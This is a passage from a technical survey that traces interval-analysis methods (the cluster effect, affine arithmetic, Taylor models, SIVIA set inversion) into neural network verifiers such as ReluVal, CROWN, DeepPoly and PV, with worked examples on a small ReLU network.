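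Kannan and Barton also found that boxes can pile up where points are only slightly infeasible. Their example is to minimize x subject to x² ≤ 0, which only x = 0 satisfies. Points just to the left of 0 have a lower objective value, so the cut-off test can't discard them, and they violate the constraint by only x². If intervals have width w and the bound on x² has an error of w, an interval at distance d from 0 can be discarded only if d² > w. At w = 0.0001, about 100 infeasible intervals remain.

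### Flat minima

If f grows like λ·rᵖ, the number of boxes along each side of the cluster is proportional to w^(α/p − 1). This number stays bounded only if the order α is at least p. Kearfott and Du give a threshold of 3 when the second derivative vanishes and the third is positive. This case can occur at an endpoint, but at an interior minimizer of a smooth function the first nonzero derivative always has even order, as with x⁴, where the threshold is 4.

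If the minimizers form a line or a larger set, as they do for (x − y)², raising the convergence order of the bounds does not prevent the pile-up, because a program with valid bounds cannot discard a box that contains a minimizer. Covering a set of dimension d takes on the order of 1/w^d boxes of width w, and d equals the input dimension n if a ReLU network is constant at its minimum on a whole linear piece. If the program needs only the minimum value and its bounds are exact on that piece, it can stop early. If the bounds are too low by K·w everywhere on the piece, it must cut the whole piece into boxes of width ε/K to find the minimum within ε.

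### The margin in verification

A verifier compares its bounds with a threshold c instead of f*. If the property f ≥ c is true, the margin is m = f* − c. A box can remain unsettled only if its smallest value is less than K·w^α above c. Every value is at least m above c, so no box remains once

w ≤ (m/K)^(1/α).

This is Wechsung and colleagues' condition with the margin in place of the tolerance. With a positive margin, the verifier can stop at a finite width even at a flat minimum. The number of boxes it needs depends on the shape of the minimum. The table gives the approximate number of unsettled boxes at the worst width, ignoring constant factors for flat minima:

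| Minimum | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, linear growth | (2K/s)ⁿ | only boxes touching the minimizer, if w is small |
| Isolated, quadratic growth | (K/√(λm))ⁿ | (2·√(K/λ))ⁿ |
| Flat in d dimensions | (K/m)^d | (K/m)^(d/2) |

Where m doesn't appear, a smaller margin only adds rounds of bisection, and the number of rounds grows like log(1/m). In the example network, best-first search with the natural extension reaches 8 − 2/2ᵏ after 2k cuts, so a margin of 0.001 takes 22 cuts and a margin of one millionth takes 42.

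Quadratic growth with an order-1 bound is much worse. For five inputs and K = λ = 1, reducing the margin from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the number of boxes from a hundred thousand to ten billion. The most boxes remain undecided at width 2m/K, where the error in the bound is twice the margin, so one more halving settles them all.

Bisection may never finish when the margin is zero, as in Hjort and Rezine's example of proving that max(x, y) ≤ 1 on the unit square. Such cases arise in searches for the largest region on which a classifier gives the same answer. The margin falls to zero as the region grows toward the decision boundary, so the last few proofs are the hardest. Slightly false properties can also be difficult, because the counterexamples may occupy a tiny region that the verifier's test points miss until the boxes shrink to about its size.

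### Separating safe from unsafe inputs

Some users want to know which inputs are safe, not just whether all of them are. A box is then settled if the property holds everywhere on it or fails everywhere on it. Any box that crosses the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs stays unsettled, however accurate the bounds are. With n input dimensions, the boundary usually has dimension n − 1, so it crosses about A/w^(n−1) boxes of width w, where A is proportional to the boundary's area.

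For the property f ≥ 10 of the example network, the boundary is the line segment from (4, 1.5) to (6, 1). The number of unsettled squares is:

| Width of the squares | Exact bounds | Natural extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 9 | 12 |
| 1/32 | 79 | 110 |
| 1/512 | 1,279 | 1,790 |

Exact bounds reduce the number of unsettled boxes by almost 30% but don't change how fast that number grows. With five inputs, each halving of the box width still multiplies it by about 16. Bounds with second-order convergence can eliminate the extra boxes near the boundary, but not the boxes that the boundary crosses.

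The same problem arises in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, where the verifier bounds the probability that a property holds. It computes a lower and an upper bound by adding up the probabilities of boxes that lie entirely on one side of the boundary. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the unsettled boxes. For a smooth distribution, halving the width of these boxes roughly halves the gap, so each extra digit of accuracy takes about 10ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes. The verifier can stop before the bounds are tight if they already prove or disprove the condition on the probability.

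No known published experiment varies the margin and counts the boxes a neural verifier needs. Bunel and colleagues report that input bisection works very well on small problems with few inputs, which fits an exponential dependence on n but doesn't test the margin's effect. In a simple experiment, researchers could take a small network whose minimum they know, move the threshold toward that minimum, and count the sub-boxes. Li and colleagues' verifier already keeps a list of unverified sub-boxes and removes them in batches, so it could supply the counts. If the count grows like log(1/m), the minimum is probably a vertex with linear growth. Growth like a power of 1/m would suggest a flat minimum, or a network that behaves like a smooth function at those box widths.

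As far as the published work shows, neural verification researchers haven't used the analysis of the cluster effect, so it counts as unused.

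## Affine arithmetic, Taylor models and symbolic bounds

Tighter bounds can leave a verifier with fewer boxes around a minimizer. Much of the looseness comes from the dependency problem, which interval analysts found several ways to reduce by computing with expressions in the inputs instead of plain intervals. Most current neural verifiers do the same.

### Hansen's generalized intervals

Hansen (1975), in *A generalized interval arithmetic*, proposed an early method of this kind. It splits each input into its midpoint xᵢ and a deviation uᵢ, which lies in [−sᵢ, sᵢ]. Every intermediate result then has the form

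A₀ + A₁u₁ + … + Aₙuₙ,

where the coefficients Aᵢ are intervals. Addition and subtraction work coefficient by coefficient. Multiplication also produces terms such as u₁u₂, and Hansen keeps the result linear by replacing one of the two factors with its interval.

Hansen (1993), in *Computing Zeros of Functions Using Generalized Interval Arithmetic*, works through the function (1 + x₁x₂)/(x₁ + x₂) on [0.8, 1] × [1, 1.2]. The product x₁x₂ is 0.99 + 1.1u₁ + 0.9u₂ + u₁u₂. Replacing u₂ in the last term with [−0.1, 0.1] gives

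x₁x₂ = 0.99 + [1, 1.2]·u₁ + 0.9u₂.

After the division, the final interval is [0.978, 1.012], while ordinary interval arithmetic gives [0.818, 1.223]. The true range is [0.98, 1].

In 1975 Hansen described the remaining error as a second-order effect, so it shrinks like the error of a centered form. He warned that the method may not help when second-order quantities aren't negligible, and he called his rules for multiplication and division tentative.

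### Affine forms

João Comba and Jorge Stolfi introduced affine arithmetic in 1993 for computer graphics. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, represent each quantity by an affine form,

x̂ = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + … + xₙεₙ.

The coefficients are ordinary numbers. Each noise symbol εᵢ stands for an unknown value in [−1, 1], and the same symbol has the same value wherever it appears. An input in [a, b] gets its own noise symbol ε and becomes (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)·ε. To turn an affine form back into an interval, we take x₀ plus or minus the sum of the |xᵢ|.

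Addition, subtraction and multiplication by a constant are exact, apart from rounding, so x̂ − x̂ is 0. For any other operation, the program picks a linear function of the operands that approximates the result and adds a new noise symbol to cover the approximation error. The simplest rule for a product is

x̂·ŷ = x₀y₀ + Σᵢ (x₀yᵢ + y₀xᵢ)·εᵢ + (Σ|xᵢ|)·(Σ|yᵢ|)·ε_new.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo use x(10 − x) to show how natural extensions behave on small intervals. The last column adds the result of the product rule:

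| Interval for x | True range | Natural extension | Affine form |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 5] | [21, 25] | [15, 35] | [21, 27] |
| [3.9, 4.1] | [23.79, 24.19] | [23.01, 25.01] | [23.79, 24.21] |

The natural extension is five times too wide in both rows. The affine form is 50% too wide in the first row but only 5% too wide in the second, because its error shrinks with the square of the input interval's width.

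The new symbols are the main difference from Hansen's method. In Hansen's example, subtracting x₁x₂ from itself leaves u₁ with the coefficient [1, 1.2] − [1, 1.2] = [−0.2, 0.2], so the result is [−0.02, 0.02]. In affine arithmetic, the error of the product has its own symbol with a single coefficient, and the subtraction gives 0. *Affine Arithmetic*, a project page from Stolfi's university, UNICAMP, lists this cancellation as an advantage over Hansen's arithmetic.

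To account for rounding, Stolfi and de Figueiredo add up the rounding errors of all the coefficients and assign the total to a new symbol. Just rounding a coefficient up or down isn't enough, because either change would alter how the quantity varies with others that share that coefficient's symbol.

Affine forms can also give worse bounds than plain intervals. On [0, 2], the natural extension of x·x is exactly [0, 4], but the affine product rule gives 1 + 2ε₁ + ε₂, whose range is [−2, 4].

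### The joint range is a zonotope

Suppose m quantities have affine forms that share the symbols ε₁ to εₙ. If we collect the coefficients of εᵢ into a vector vᵢ and the central values into a vector c, the m quantities together form the point

c + ε₁v₁ + … + εₙvₙ.

As one symbol runs from −1 to 1, the point moves along a line segment. The symbols vary independently, so the set of all possible points is c plus the sum of n segments. This set is a zonotope, the image of a cube under a linear map and a shift.

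The two hidden neurons of the example network, f(x, y) = relu(2x + 3y) − relu(x − y) on [4, 6] × [1, 5], show what the joint range adds. With x = 5 + ε₁ and y = 3 + 2ε₂, their inputs are

2x + 3y = 19 + 2ε₁ + 6ε₂ and x − y = 2 + ε₁ − 2ε₂.

The joint range is a parallelogram with corners (11, 3), (15, 5), (27, 1) and (23, −1). Its area is 40, while the rectangle [11, 27] × [−1, 5] that interval arithmetic uses has area 96. The natural extension's false minimum, 11 − 5 = 6, comes from the point (11, 5), which is in the rectangle but outside the parallelogram. When the first quantity is 11, the second must be 3, and the output is 8.

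A layer of a network applies a linear map before its activation functions, and a linear map always takes a zonotope to another zonotope. Boxes don't have this property. If we rotate a square by 45 degrees and enclose the result in an upright box, the box is √2 times as wide as the square. If we keep rotating and enclosing each new box in the same way, the box after eight steps is 16 times as wide as the square, although the square has returned to its original position. Interval analysts call this growth the wrapping effect, and reducing it was one of the uses Hansen found for generalized intervals.

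### A ReLU rule for affine forms

An affine form with the interval [l, u] passes through relu unchanged if l ≥ 0 and becomes 0 if u ≤ 0. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a linear approximation αz. The difference relu(z) − αz is linear on either side of 0, so its extreme values are among those at l, 0 and u, which are −αl, 0 and (1 − α)·u. For α between 0 and 1, the difference therefore ranges from 0 to the larger of −αl and (1 − α)·u. This range is narrowest when the two are equal, which happens at

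α = u/(u − l).

The difference then lies between 0 and −ul/(u − l). If δ is half of that upper limit, δ = −ul/(2(u − l)), the rule is

relu(ẑ) = αẑ + δ + δ·ε_new.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo recommend this choice, the Chebyshev approximation, for functions in general because it minimizes the largest error. For functions with second derivatives, they require the error to be quadratic in the width of the operands. ReLU can't meet this requirement at its kink, where the error of this rule, like that of other linear relaxations, is only linear in the width (order 1).

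In the example, x − y lies in [−1, 5], which gives α = 5/6 and δ = 5/12. The right neuron becomes

relu(x − y) = 25/12 + (5/6)ε₁ − (5/3)ε₂ + (5/12)ε₃.

The left neuron is stable, so subtraction gives

f = 203/12 + (7/6)ε₁ + (23/3)ε₂ − (5/12)ε₃.

The absolute values of the last three coefficients add up to 111/12, and the interval for f is about [7.67, 26.17]. This proves f ≥ 7 without bisecting the box.

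The rule can produce a negative lower bound, although relu is never negative. For example, the form for relu(x − y) has the interval [−0.83, 5]. A verifier can intersect this interval with the natural extension's [0, 5], but the form it passes to the next layer still includes the negative values.

### Separate lower and upper bounds

A verifier can instead bound each neuron's value below and above by linear functions of the inputs. ReluVal's symbolic intervals have this form. In Wang and colleagues' worked example, the left neuron's lower and upper bounds are both 2x + 3y, and the right neuron's are 0 and x − y. Subtracting the right neuron from the left gives a lower bound of x + 4y and an upper bound of 2x + 3y. Over the input ranges, these give the interval [8, 27].

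This interval contains the true range, but x + 4y isn't a valid lower bound at every point. At (4, 5) it equals 24, while f is 23, because x − y is −1 there and its relu is 0. The rule used in the example keeps a neuron's upper function whenever that function's largest value is positive, which can produce bounds that exclude part of the true range. For relu(x) + relu(−x) on [−1, 1], the rule would keep x and −x, and their sum would give |x| an upper bound of 0, although |x| reaches 1.

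Wang and colleagues' pseudocode avoids the error by replacing the upper function with its largest value if the function can be negative. In the example, the right neuron then has the interval [0, 5] and the output has [6, 27], which is no tighter than the natural extension. The pseudocode's symbolic intervals therefore help mainly where neurons are stable and the linear functions pass through unchanged.

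CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used bounding methods, handle an unstable neuron better. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* describes both as using the standard linear relaxation with a lower line λz, where λ = 1 if u is at least |l| and λ = 0 otherwise. In the example, x − y is now a lower bound on the right neuron, so x + 4y is an upper bound on f. The result is [7.67, 26].

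| Method | Interval for f | Excess width |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extension | [6, 27] | 3 |
| Mean value form | [7, 27] | 2 |
| ReluVal, pseudocode | [6, 27] | 3 |
| ReluVal, worked example | [8, 27] | 1 |
| Affine form | [7.67, 26.17] | 0.5 |
| CROWN and DeepPoly | [7.67, 26] | 0.33 |
| True range | [8, 26] | 0 |

Affine forms help most when later layers use the same neuron more than once. Let r = relu(z) with z in [−1, 1], let the next layer compute r + 1 and r + 2, and let the output be the second minus the first. The output is always 1. Affine arithmetic represents the error in r with a single symbol, which cancels in the subtraction, so the result is exactly 1. If we instead carry separate bounds forward, with z below r and (z + 1)/2 above it, the output's interval is [0, 2], because the calculation uses the upper line for one copy of r and the lower line for the other.

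CROWN and DeepPoly avoid this by working backward. They write the output as a function of the last hidden layer, then replace each layer's neurons with bounds in terms of the previous layer. In the example, r cancels before they replace it. But they need the interval [l, u] of every neuron, so they repeat the backward pass for each layer, and the number of substitution steps grows quadratically with the number of layers. Affine forms need only one forward pass, but the two lines around each unstable neuron must be parallel.

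### Taylor models and Neumaier's criticism

A Taylor model represents a quantity by a polynomial in the inputs, of degree at most d, plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial omits. To multiply two Taylor models, a program multiplies the polynomials, keeps the terms up to degree d, and adds bounds on the other products to the interval. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino popularized the method from 1996 on. Its best-known success is a 2001 calculation of asteroid orbits with guaranteed bounds.

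In *Taylor forms*, Neumaier (2002) reviews the method and disputes some of the claims made for it. He traces multivariate Taylor forms to Oscar Lanford, around 1980, and to a detailed description by Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer in 1984. His main technical point is that a Taylor model replaces the problem of bounding a function with that of bounding a polynomial, which may be just as hard.

The function x(10 − x) on [3, 5] illustrates this. With x = 4 + u, its Taylor model of degree 2 is 24 + 2u − u², with no remainder. Evaluating this polynomial with intervals gives 24 + [−2, 2] − [0, 1] = [21, 26], but the true range is [21, 25]. On an interval of half-width h around 4, the excess is h² for every h up to 1. The convergence order is therefore only 2, however high the degree of the polynomial. An order of 2 is generally too low to prevent the cluster effect at a smooth minimizer.

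Makino's thesis outlines a better way to bound the polynomial when its linear part dominates. The method applies a contractor within the bounding calculation, shrinking the interval to a part that must contain the maximizer. In the example, the linear part 2u is largest at u = 1, and −u² varies by only 1 over the interval, so the maximizer must be within 1/2 of u = 1. Shrinking the interval to [0.5, 1] and recentering the polynomial lowers the upper bound from 26 to 25.0625, and a second round lowers it to about 25.004.

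Neumaier also warns that Taylor forms usually overestimate badly on wide boxes, where they can be worse than the natural extension. He recommends them for complicated functions whose inputs vary by a few percent. One paper from Berz's group had claimed that Taylor models "offer a cure for the dimensionality curse", the exponential growth of work with the number of variables. Neumaier cites initial experiments by Kearfott and Arazyan in which Taylor models sometimes helped global optimization but seemed to delay that growth very little.

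The size of the polynomials supports the same conclusion. A full polynomial of degree d in n variables has C(n + d, d) coefficients, which is 252 for five inputs and degree 5, but 308,505 for 784 inputs and only degree 2.

Neumaier presents these judgments as his own opinions. He invited Berz to reply on many points, and Corliss (2002) prepared notes for a workshop to help Berz do so. Neumaier was more reserved about affine arithmetic. He thought its merits were impossible to judge because the published comparisons tested it only against naive interval evaluation, not against centered forms based on slopes.

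Higher-degree terms add little for a ReLU network, which is linear except at its kinks. Taylor models are better suited to smooth networks and to the physical systems that networks control. In a control loop, the network's output changes the system's state, which becomes the network's next input, so any overestimate at one step enlarges the next input set. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR, two verifiers for such loops, pass Taylor models through both the network and the equations of motion.

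### Where neural verifiers got these forms

The control-loop verifiers are most clearly derived from the earlier work, since they use both its method and its name. The connections are less direct for the other forms.

Affine forms seem to have reached neural verifiers through program analysis. Abstract interpretation is a theory for proving facts about programs by computing with sets of possible values, and an abstract domain is a type of set it can use. In 2009, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot described Taylor1+, a zonotope domain built on affine forms. In 2018, AI2, an early neural verifier, applied abstract interpretation to networks. DeepZ uses zonotopes and bounds each unstable neuron between parallel lines.

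Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, define a zonotope by the constraints zᵢ = aᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼεⱼ. These are affine forms, and even use the same letter ε. De Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002) had already made the connection in their talk *Affine Arithmetic*, where one slide reads "AA is zonotope arithmetic!" Zonotope verifiers thus acquired affine arithmetic through another field that had adopted it earlier.

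ReluVal is a borderline case. Wang and colleagues cite De Figueiredo and Stolfi's *Affine Arithmetic* (2004), but only for the dependency problem. That paper describes how to handle the problem by tracking how computed quantities depend on the inputs. Wang and colleagues present symbolic interval propagation, which has the same purpose, as one of their core contributions.

The same thing happens in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*. It cites Stolfi and de Figueiredo's 1997 book for the point that long chains of operations worsen the dependency problem, and credits the countermeasure to Wang and colleagues.

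ReluVal's symbolic intervals are not strictly affine forms, because they have separate lower and upper functions. Tupper's *Multi-Dimensional Linear Intervals* (1996) had already defined intervals of this type, whose endpoints are linear functions of several parameters, each ranging from 0 to 1. De Figueiredo and Stolfi list Tupper's arithmetic as an alternative to their own and mention that GrafEq, a program for plotting equations, is based on it. By the citation test, ReluVal's symbolic intervals are a reinvention.

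CROWN and DeepPoly also use separate linear bounds. Accounts of their origins link them to abstract interpretation and earlier neural verifiers, not to Tupper or Hansen, so "reinvented" is the best label for them too, for now.

Some verifiers arrived at affine forms in a different notation. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, describe a method that stores a linear function for each neuron and a matrix of errors. Each entry gives the largest change that one earlier neuron's approximation error can cause. This is an affine form whose extra symbols run from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1. Before comparing two outputs, the method subtracts their errors entry by entry, as affine arithmetic does. Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute the method to the latest version of Neurify, ReluVal's successor.

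They also extend it to sigmoid and tanh. Henriksen and Lomuscio minimize the area between the curve and each bounding line, whereas Stolfi and de Figueiredo minimize the largest gap between the curve and its approximation. In some cases the best line is a tangent that touches the curve at (u² − l²)/(2(u − l)) by their formula, which simplifies to the midpoint of the interval.

*Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, by the interval analysts Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), uses affine forms with noise symbols, but the paper it cites for them is about affine structures on abelian Lie groups, an unrelated topic in pure mathematics. The mistake probably doesn't reflect ignorance of interval analysis, since Bánhelyi has also worked on network verification with Csendes, one of the researchers who compared bisection rules in that field.

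### Fewer boxes, more work per box

To prove f ≥ 7.9 for the example network, best-first search with the natural extension takes ten cuts. With affine forms, one cut at y = 3 is enough, as it is with the mean value form and the linear relaxation.

De Figueiredo and Stolfi report a similar saving for plotting the curve x² + y² + xy − (xy)²/2 − 1/4 = 0. Their program subdivides the plane and discards every cell that it can prove contains no part of the curve. It kept 246 cells with interval arithmetic and 70 with affine arithmetic, while an exact method would have kept 66. Stolfi and de Figueiredo estimate that if the natural extension makes the range σ times too wide, affine arithmetic can reduce the number of evaluations by a factor of up to σⁿ for n inputs, which is 3,125 for σ = 5 and n = 5. The estimate assumes that the boxes are small enough for affine arithmetic's own error to be negligible.

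Each evaluation takes longer, though, because the work for an affine operation grows with the number of symbols. A collision-avoidance network has 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, so an affine form could accumulate 305 symbols if every neuron were unstable. ReluVal's two linear functions need at most 12 numbers per neuron. Wang and colleagues found that symbolic intervals reduced the error of the output bounds by 85.67%, and in their ablation this saved nearly all of the running time.

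Szász and Bánhelyi measured widths and times for four methods on six published ReLU networks. Besides affine forms and separate bounds, they tested "symbolic propagation", which adds a new variable between 0 and −ul/(u − l) for each unstable neuron. The table shows the average output width for three of the networks when each input interval has width 0.02:

| Layers × neurons | Natural extension | Symbolic propagation | Affine forms | Separate bounds |
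|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 4.70 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 1,088.51 | 1.20 | 9.35 | 123.84 |
| 6 × 500 | 35.15 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 2.83 |

The middle two methods, affine arithmetic and symbolic propagation, should give the same widths in exact arithmetic, because the new variable in symbolic propagation is a shifted and rescaled noise symbol. But the affine widths are larger in every row, and up to about 320 times as large when the input intervals have width 0.1. At least one of the programs must differ from the method it is meant to implement. The printed affine rule gives the new symbol an interval as its coefficient instead of a number. If the program does this too, errors can't fully cancel, just as they can't in Hansen's arithmetic.

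Compared with the natural extension, symbolic propagation took about four to five times as long on a graphics processor and made the output intervals on these networks between 8 and about 900 times narrower. Szász and Bánhelyi didn't bisect any boxes, but we can estimate when the tighter bounds would justify the extra time. If each level of bisection doubles the number of boxes, a bound that takes five times as long saves time overall once it removes more than about 2.3 levels from every branch. The proof of f ≥ 7.9 saved far more levels than that.

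## Set inversion and maps of the inputs that satisfy a condition

A verifier that stops at the first counterexample tells the user little about the rest of the box. A controller that fails in one corner may be safe everywhere else, and its designers may want to know where. Set inversion answers that question by finding all inputs whose outputs fall in a given set. If Y is the set of acceptable outputs, the goal is to describe

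S = {x in X : f(x) is in Y},

which is the preimage of Y in the box X. For the condition f ≥ 12, Y is the interval [12, ∞).

### The SIVIA algorithm

The standard algorithm is SIVIA, short for Set Inversion via Interval Analysis, which comes from Jaulin and Walter's *Set Inversion via Interval Analysis for Nonlinear Bounded-Error Estimation* (1993). A second paper from the same year, Jaulin and Walter's *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, gives it in a few steps. Starting with X on a stack, the algorithm takes a box from the stack and computes an interval F for f on it. There are three outcomes:

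- **Inside.** If F is contained in Y, every point of the box belongs to S, and the box joins the inner paving.
- **Outside.** If F and Y have no point in common, no point of the box belongs to S, and the algorithm discards it.
- **Undecided.** Otherwise, the algorithm bisects the box and puts both halves on the stack. If the box is already no wider than a tolerance ε, it goes on a list of undecided boxes instead.

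When the stack is empty, the inner paving and the undecided boxes together form the outer paving. S contains the inner paving and lies within the outer paving.

As ε shrinks, both pavings converge to S under conditions that Jaulin and Walter call realistic, but these conditions exclude some sets. If we ask for f = 12 instead of f ≥ 12 in the example network, S is a line segment. No box with positive width and height fits inside a segment, so the inner paving stays empty for every ε.

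Jaulin and Walter wanted to fit models to measurements. The usual method picks the parameter values with the smallest total error. If several combinations of values fit equally well, it returns only one, without indicating that others exist. A global optimizer would avoid local minima, but the engineer often wants every combination that is consistent with the data. If each measurement has a known maximum error, these combinations form a set S, which SIVIA can enclose. Jaulin and Walter also use SIVIA to find the parameter values that make a control system stable. *Thick set inversion* adds robot localization to these uses and notes more than twenty years of work with interval methods.

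### Minimization, proof and set inversion

The set Y stays fixed during the run, unlike a minimizer's best value, so the final pavings don't depend on the order in which SIVIA processes the boxes. Jaulin and Walter can therefore search depth-first using a stack, and they report that the stack needs surprisingly little memory.

A proof of f ≥ c is the special case in which the inner paving covers all of X. A verifier needs only the lower end of each interval for this proof. SIVIA also uses the upper end, to prove that boxes lie outside S. It needs the tolerance ε because boxes that cross the boundary of S can't be proved inside or outside it, however small they are.

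### A map of the example network

We apply SIVIA to f(x, y) = relu(2x + 3y) − relu(x − y) on [4, 6] × [1, 5] with the condition f ≥ 12, using the natural extension and ε = 1. As before, we cut the longer side of each box, or the x side if the two are equal.

| Box | Interval for f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 6] × [1, 5] | [6, 27] | Bisect |
| [4, 6] × [3, 5] | [14, 27] | Inside |
| [4, 6] × [1, 3] | [6, 20] | Bisect |
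| [4, 5] × [1, 3] | [7, 18] | Bisect |
| [5, 6] × [1, 3] | [8, 19] | Bisect |
| [4, 5] × [1, 2] | [7, 14] | Undecided |
| [4, 5] × [2, 3] | [11, 18] | Undecided |
| [5, 6] × [1, 2] | [8, 15] | Undecided |
| [5, 6] × [2, 3] | [12, 19] | Inside |

With ε = 1/4, the search continues down to squares of width 1/4. Everything above y = 2.25 is inside, and the map below that line looks like this, with each square labeled by its lower left corner:

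| y | x = 4 | 4.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ? | in | in | in | in | in | in | in |
| 1.75 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | in | in | in |
| 1.5 | out | out | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 1.25 | out | out | out | out | out | out | ? | ? |
| 1 | out | out | out | out | out | out | out | out |

The undecided squares lie along the true boundary, the line segment from (4, 2) to (6, 1.5). The segment passes through 8 of the 14 squares and touches 4 more at a corner. The remaining 2 lie entirely outside S and are undecided only because the natural extension gives too wide an interval.

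The pavings also bound the area of S, which is 6.5 out of a total of 8:

| Tolerance | Undecided squares | Area of inner paving | Area of outer paving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 5.75 | 7.5 |
| 1/4 | 14 | 6.125 | 7 |
| 1/8 | 28 | 6.3125 | 6.75 |
| 1/64 | 224 | 6.477 | 6.531 |

Once the tolerance reaches 1/2, each further halving doubles the number of undecided squares and halves their total area. The number grows faster with more inputs (see the section on the cluster effect). Jaulin and Walter considered SIVIA practical for problems with fewer than about ten parameters.

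### Domains of validity

Adam, Karras and colleagues (2015), in *Reliable estimation of a neural network's domain of validity*, applied SIVIA to neural networks before ReluVal existed. They treated the inputs of a trained network as the unknown parameters in Jaulin and Walter's method. The domain of validity of a classifier is the set of inputs for which its output for some class exceeds a certainty threshold. If outputs run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.9, finding this domain means inverting the interval [0.9, 1].

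Adam, Likas and Vrahatis (2017), in *Interval Analysis Based Neural Network Inversion*, proposed inversion as a way to evaluate how well a network generalizes, which researchers normally estimate by testing it on examples kept out of training. *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance and Explaining Neural Classifier Decisions* (2022) used SIVIA to study which input features matter to a classifier.

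Nasiotis (2023) moved the algorithm to graphics processors (GPUs) in *Accelerating SIVIA (Set Inversion via Interval Analysis)*. Across three test problems, including a neural classifier, the results ranged from slowdowns to an 8,000-fold speedup over the sequential version. In one benchmark, the GPU bisected boxes faster than a CPU only when there were at least one or two thousand to bisect at a time.

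All this work inherited set inversion from Jaulin and Walter, whom it credits. But it dealt with generalization and explanation, and the verifiers that later mapped safe and unsafe inputs developed separately.

### ReluVal's map of an unsafe range

ReluVal normally stops at the first counterexample. In an optional mode, it keeps splitting the input region to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues report three of the resulting maps for the collision-avoidance networks. In the first, the network should advise a strong right turn. The distance to the intruder ranges from 400 to 10,000, while both angles and both speeds are fixed, so the map has one dimension.

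With a precision of 10⁻⁶, ReluVal proved 163,915 pieces safe, labeled 98,229 "adversarial" and left 1 unsure. The boundary is at a distance of about 6,402. (These counts add up to 262,145, one more than the 262,144 pieces that the text mentions. The latter is 2¹⁸, the number that 18 rounds of bisection would produce, so one of the counts is probably off by one.)

The label "adversarial" is weaker than SIVIA's "outside". ReluVal labels a piece adversarial when a test point inside it, by default the midpoint, violates the property. Each of those pieces therefore contains an unsafe input, but this doesn't prove that every distance from 6,402 to 10,000 is unsafe. To prove that, ReluVal would have to apply SIVIA's second test and show that the output bounds rule out a strong right turn throughout each piece.

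SIVIA would also need far fewer boxes for a map like this. With a single boundary point and accurate bounds, each bisection settles one half and leaves the other undecided, so after 18 rounds the map would have 18 settled intervals and 1 undecided one. ReluVal has to keep cutting the unsafe side because it has no test that can prove a whole piece unsafe. The safe pieces seem to be as small as the unsafe ones, since they make up 62.5% of the pieces and cover 62.5% of the range. Either ReluVal cut them further than necessary or the table counts larger safe intervals in units of the smallest piece.

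Wang and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Jaulin and Walter, but only as an example of the successful application of interval analysis. They cite no source for the map itself, so by the citation test it is an incomplete reinvention.

### Adding up the settled boxes

A map in five dimensions is hard to visualize, and often the user only wants to know what fraction of the input space is safe. This fraction is easy to compute from boxes because the volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. In the example, the pavings at tolerance 1/4 prove that between 76.6% and 87.5% of the inputs satisfy f ≥ 12. To prove that at least 80% do, SIVIA would need a tolerance of 1/16.

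PV, the probabilistic verifier from earlier sections, does this calculation with probabilities in place of volumes (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, 2025). It stores only the two running bounds, not the settled boxes, and stops when the bounds are tight enough to answer the user's question instead of at a fixed tolerance.

The question may involve several probabilities. For example, a common fairness rule requires the rate of favorable decisions for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. PV bounds each probability and then applies interval arithmetic to the bounds. If the first rate is in [0.50, 0.54] and the second is in [0.58, 0.62], the ratio is in [0.806, 0.931], which proves that the network satisfies the rule.

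PV handles inputs that SIVIA's original description doesn't cover. It splits an unbounded input first at 0, then at points twice as far out each time, until the remaining tail is too improbable to matter. It splits a categorical input into one category and all the others. On a robustness problem for the collision-avoidance networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier verifier.

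Boetius and colleagues prove that PV eventually reaches an answer if the network's output equals the threshold only with probability 0 and the final condition doesn't hold with exact equality. The first assumption is needed because a ReLU network can be constant on a whole linear piece. If that constant equals the threshold and the bounds are loose, PV may never be able to decide whether the boxes in that piece satisfy the condition.

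PV always splits the boxes with the largest probability, since settling those would improve the bounds most. Boetius and colleagues credit the idea to FairSquare, an earlier fairness verifier. But Jaulin and Walter had used the same rule in 1993 to find confidence regions in Bayesian statistics, the smallest sets that contain the unknown parameters with a given probability, such as 95%. Their procedure repeatedly bisects the box with the largest probability and adds up the boxes' probabilities to enclose the region from inside and outside. Boetius and colleagues' related-work review doesn't discuss set inversion, so this is another reinvention.

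### Preimages with slanted sides

Boxes are a poor fit for a slanted boundary. Preimage approximation replaces them with polytopes, regions bounded by flat faces at any angle, which come directly from the verifier's linear bounds. On the whole box of the example, the linear relaxation gives

(7x + 23y − 5)/6 ≤ f(x, y) ≤ x + 4y.

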